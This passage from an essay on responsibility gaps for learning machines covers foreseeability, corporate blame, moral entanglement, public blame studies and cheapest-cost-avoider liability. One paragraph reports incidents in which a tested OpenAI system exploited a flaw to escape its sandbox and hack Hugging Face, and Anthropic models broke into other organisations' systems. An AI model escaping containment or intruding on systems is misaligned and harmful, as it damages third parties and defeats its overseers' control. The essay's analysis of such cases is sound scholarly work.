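Matthias's gap is the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. But closing this gap can leave the others open. A hospital might accept the blame for a wrong diagnosis and pay the patient, while her doctor still cannot explain the diagnosis to her. A large bureaucracy can also produce these gaps without any learning machines.

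### What designers can foresee

Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted the executive's half-hour wait. But the elevator's objective was a low average wait, which allows an occasional very long one. Suppose that under one schedule, each of 1,000 passengers waits 40 seconds. Under another, 999 passengers wait 35 seconds and one waits half an hour, for an average of about 37 seconds. A system that minimises the average will choose the second schedule. An engineer can work this out before the elevator carries anyone, and add a heavy penalty for waits over five minutes.

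Matthias anticipates this kind of reply in a footnote, saying that a statistical fact, such as 97% of elevators operating within 1% of their best performance, doesn't answer the question of responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But a speeding driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone either, and people still blame him if he does.

However, someone who foresees a kind of error is not always to blame for it. Matthias also discusses software that looks for lung cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. With one cutoff, the software misses ten of them and wrongly alarms 45 healthy people. With a more cautious cutoff, it misses one and alarms 180. A programmer who picks the cautious cutoff knows that about 135 more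 healthy people will get terrible news. She has probably chosen well, so those people have no one to blame, but she can explain and defend her choice to them.

*The risks of autonomous machines* similarly argues that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly at fault, so there is no responsibility gap. On this view, the real problem is how to build machines that impose only a morally acceptable level of risk.

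Designers may also fail to foresee an error because they never looked for it. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes two views of when people are to blame for their ignorance. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks the ignorance must result from something they did earlier while knowing it was wrong. George Sher thinks it is enough that the ignorance comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. A designer who predicted medical spending because the whole industry did, and who never thought of comparing it with patients' health, may be blameless on Zimmerman's view and blameworthy on Sher's. Sher's view fits professional work better, because people rely on engineers to think of checks that would not occur to anyone else. On Zimmerman's view, a company would benefit if its staff never asked awkward questions.

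Two incidents that became public in July 2026 come closer to the kind of case Matthias described. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an OpenAI system being tested found an unknown software flaw, used it to escape from its sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it), and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Some prompts had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error meant they were not.

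No human decided to break in, which is partly why commentators thought a prosecution for hacking unlikely. But companies build sandboxes because they foresee that a system might do damage outside one. OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm, so whether it deserves blame depends on how carefully it built the sandbox. An unknown flaw is a better excuse than a configuration error, which is an ordinary human mistake. In a separate case that August, the Ninth Circuit took the view that a person, not an AI agent, accesses a computer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In the court's view, when customers send Perplexity's shopping agent to Amazon, the customer is the person accessing Amazon's computers.

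### Blaming the company instead of its staff

A company can deserve blame even if none of its employees does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, partly because its decisions can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company releases a screening tool only if the proxy is sound and the tests were thorough, and three managers vote on each question separately.

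| | Is the proxy sound? | Were the tests thorough? | Release the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes |

The company releases a tool that two of its three managers would have held back. If the tool harms applicants, B and C can say they thought it wasn't ready, and A can say she made an honest judgement. It still makes sense to blame the company, which adopted this way of voting and can withdraw the tool.

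Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports List's suggestion that some AI systems are enough like group agents to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility themselves. The comparison is not convincing for a feed ranker or a credit-scoring model. Unlike a company, these systems have no money to pay compensation and no people who can take criticism seriously and change how they work.

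Fining a company may mostly hurt shareholders who knew nothing about the tool, while the managers carry on as before. The law also sometimes requires that particular people knew something, as in Robby Starbuck's defamation case against Google. Blaming the company should therefore not replace asking what its managers did.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze accepts that the people who build an autonomous system may not deserve blame for the harm it does, but argues that they still have a duty to take responsibility for it. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a later article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Goetze compares these builders to parents. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour expects the parents to apologise, help put things right and try to stop it happening again, even though they didn't control the child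 or know what would happen.

Goetze calls the underlying relationship "moral entanglement". It exists when part of someone's identity is so closely tied to another person or thing that it is unclear where their own agency ends. The developers of a loan system and the bank employees who run it are entangled with it through their professional roles. They should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and fix them. If nobody can explain its decisions, they should replace it.

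This gives a rejected borrower something useful even if nobody was careless. But companies can choose their software's objectives and withdraw it from service, which parents can't do with their children, so comparing companies to parents makes them look less responsible than they often are. A company might also prefer apologising for its system to admitting that it ignored a warning. The duty may be too demanding for a junior bank employee, who can neither explain the score nor replace the system.

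In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue for sharing the duty more widely. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence, so he does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result, which would make the radiologist responsible for this death. But the radiologist had disagreed with the AI before and been wrong. If the AI is right in 80 of every 100 such disagreements, a radiologist who always overruled it would make 80 mistakes, instead of the 20 he would make by always deferring to it. He is hard to blame for deferring if that harms fewer patients.

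Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to accept some responsibility voluntarily, without being strictly to blame. This approach avoids putting all the responsibility on the doctor who happened to be on duty. But it gives a family making a claim little protection if the hospital and the software company decline.

### Whether every gap needs filling

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, either someone is responsible for what a machine did, in which case there is no gap, or nobody is, in which case the wish to blame someone is misplaced and there is still no gap. Tigard thinks existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

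The argument works well for blame, but less well for the other things people want after being harmed. A man who gets a false cancer diagnosis can reasonably ask for an explanation and perhaps compensation, even if no one was at fault. Existing practices can also be slow to adapt, as the dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores showed.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) connects this dispute to an older one about "reactive attitudes", the resentment, gratitude and similar feelings that people have towards those who treat them badly or well. Some philosophers think that resentment is justified only if the person resented already meets certain conditions, such as having had control. On that view, a machine could cause harm for which it would be unjustified to resent anyone. Others think that responsibility depends partly on what a community reasonably expects of people.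 A community could then prevent some responsibility gaps by expecting more of engineers, though it would have to tell them in advance.

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome because people face what he calls tragic choices, in which someone cannot meet one moral claim without failing another. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will wrong or fail somebody whatever she does. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the distress. Letting a machine choose could spare everyone the distress, but only if people don't then insist on holding a human responsible. Danaher claims only that this trade-off is sometimes worthwhile.

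Someone has to give the machine a rule. If the rule is to save the most years of healthy life, the 50-year-old will usually live, and the person who wrote the rule has made the tragic choice for every such pair of patients. Settling this beforehand has real advantages, since the public can debate the rule and no exhausted doctor has to decide alone at night. But whoever wrote the rule should still have to defend it, and not blame the algorithm as Boris Johnson did in 2020.

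### One objective or many small choices

Matthias's argument is weakest where one company chose the objective and could watch the results. Facebook's managers, for example, could not claim ignorance about angry reactions once the company's data scientists had measured which posts drew them. A system that keeps learning may surprise its makers once, but if they have the data to notice a pattern and the power to correct it, surprise becomes a weaker excuse the longer the pattern continues.

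The argument is stronger where harm comes from many small choices. Suppose 20 teams each make one change to a feed, and each change causes another 0.05% of users to see something harmful. The company reviews only changes that affect more than 0.1%, so it reviews none of them. Together the changes affect 1% of users, or 100,000 people on a service with ten million. Every team followed the rules and caused an effect too small to worry about. The best candidate for blame is whoever decided to review changes one at a time without assigning anyone to track their combined effect.

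If the 20 changes came from 20 separate companies, there might be no such person. Each company could see only its own contribution, and none could stop the others. This is closer to a real gap in culpability, and it has little to do with learning machines. A regulator might be able to see the total, but it hardly deserves blame for failing to act before it had the power or the data.

In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) argues that keeping better records does not solve this problem. In his example of a hiring decision, data scientists designed the model, personnel staff selected the variables, recruiters interpreted the recommendations, managers approved the hire and compliance officers checked the procedure. The company can reconstruct every step, but nobody can answer for the whole decision. Heilbrunn calls this auditability without accountability,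 and suggests that companies are getting better at tracing how decisions were made but worse at ensuring that someone answers for them.

His paper supports this with illustrations rather than data, so the trend is uncertain. The distinction is still useful, because a log can show that a manager approved a tool without showing that she understood it or had the power to refuse. A company can deal with much of the problem by naming someone in advance who must answer for the whole tool, and giving that person the authority to stop it.

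### Whom the public blames

The public may not blame the same parties that philosophers think it is fair to blame. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal accidents in which two drivers, human or machine, shared control of a car. In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over and hit a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the second driver, whether human or machine. In other versions, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When one was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

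The idea of a moral crumple zone would predict this pattern. Someone who reviews a machine's decisions is often in the position of the second driver, and may take most of the blame when both they and the machine make a mistake.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found a related effect in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2022. Participants read about a company whose hiring decisions, made by either a person or an algorithm, had discriminated against women. They were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

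People are right that software has no prejudice of its own, but that difference is a poor reason to excuse the company, which chose to use the software in both versions. Both research teams used short invented stories, and people may react differently to a real case with a named victim. Still, a company that expects less anger when an algorithm discriminates has less reason to look for that discrimination.

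### Putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm

Economists who study the law have a way to assign liability that does not depend on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the harm to the "cheapest cost avoider", the person or company that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. They will then prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

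Steven Shavell compared how negligence and strict liability, which requires no fault, affect behaviour. Either rule can make a company careful, but strict liability also gives it a reason to consider how widely to use a risky product. Under negligence, a vendor that runs every required test could sell its tool for use in ten times as many decisions and pay nothing for the extra errors. Helen Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers in the 1990s, according to the Blog of the APA.

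Suppose a fault in a screening tool will cause $6 million of harm, spread evenly over the applicants of 500 employers. The designer can fix it for $1 million, or each employer can catch its own errors by spending $20,000 on checks, a total of $10 million.

| Rule | What happens | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer pays for the harm | It fixes the fault | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
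| Each employer pays for harm to its own applicants | None of them checks | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| The law orders every employer to check | All of them check | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

Making employers liable prevents nothing, because each would have to spend $20,000 to avoid paying $12,000. They would do better to each give the designer $2,000 to fix the fault, but 500 employers may struggle to organise that, and each would like the others to pay. Making the designer liable gets the fault fixed without negotiation.

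The answer depends on the number of employers. With 50, their checks would cost $1 million in total, the same as the designer's fix, and with fewer they would be cheaper, as long as they worked equally well.

It also changes if only employers can see the errors. Suppose the model is sound, but 60 of the 500 employers keep their records in an unusual format that it misreads, causing $100,000 of harm at each. The designer's $1 million would prevent nothing, while checks by those 60 employers would cost $1.2 million and prevent all $6 million of harm. Liability should fall on the employers, provided they can tell that their records are unusual. If they can't, each faces an average loss of $12,000 and again has no reason to spend $20,000 on a check. The designer may be able to solve this cheaply by telling its customers which formats cause trouble. If so, it should be liable for failing to warn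 them.

Many real tools have both kinds of fault, so it makes sense to hold the designer liable for errors in the model and the operator liable for errors in its own data and use. The rule also fails if the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply cannot pay for it. A small vendor facing $6 million in claims might go bankrupt, and if it expects to, it has less reason to spend $1 million on a fix.

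The approach requires putting a price on every harm, which is easier for a wrecked car than for an applicant's wrongful rejection or a child's depression. It can also place the loss on the wrong person. K.G.M. could have deleted Instagram at no financial cost, so under a rule that counted only money, she might be considered the cheapest preventer and have to bear the loss herself. Calabresi held that justice limits what may be done to lower costs, and a child who says she cannot stop scrolling is a good example of why that limit is needed.
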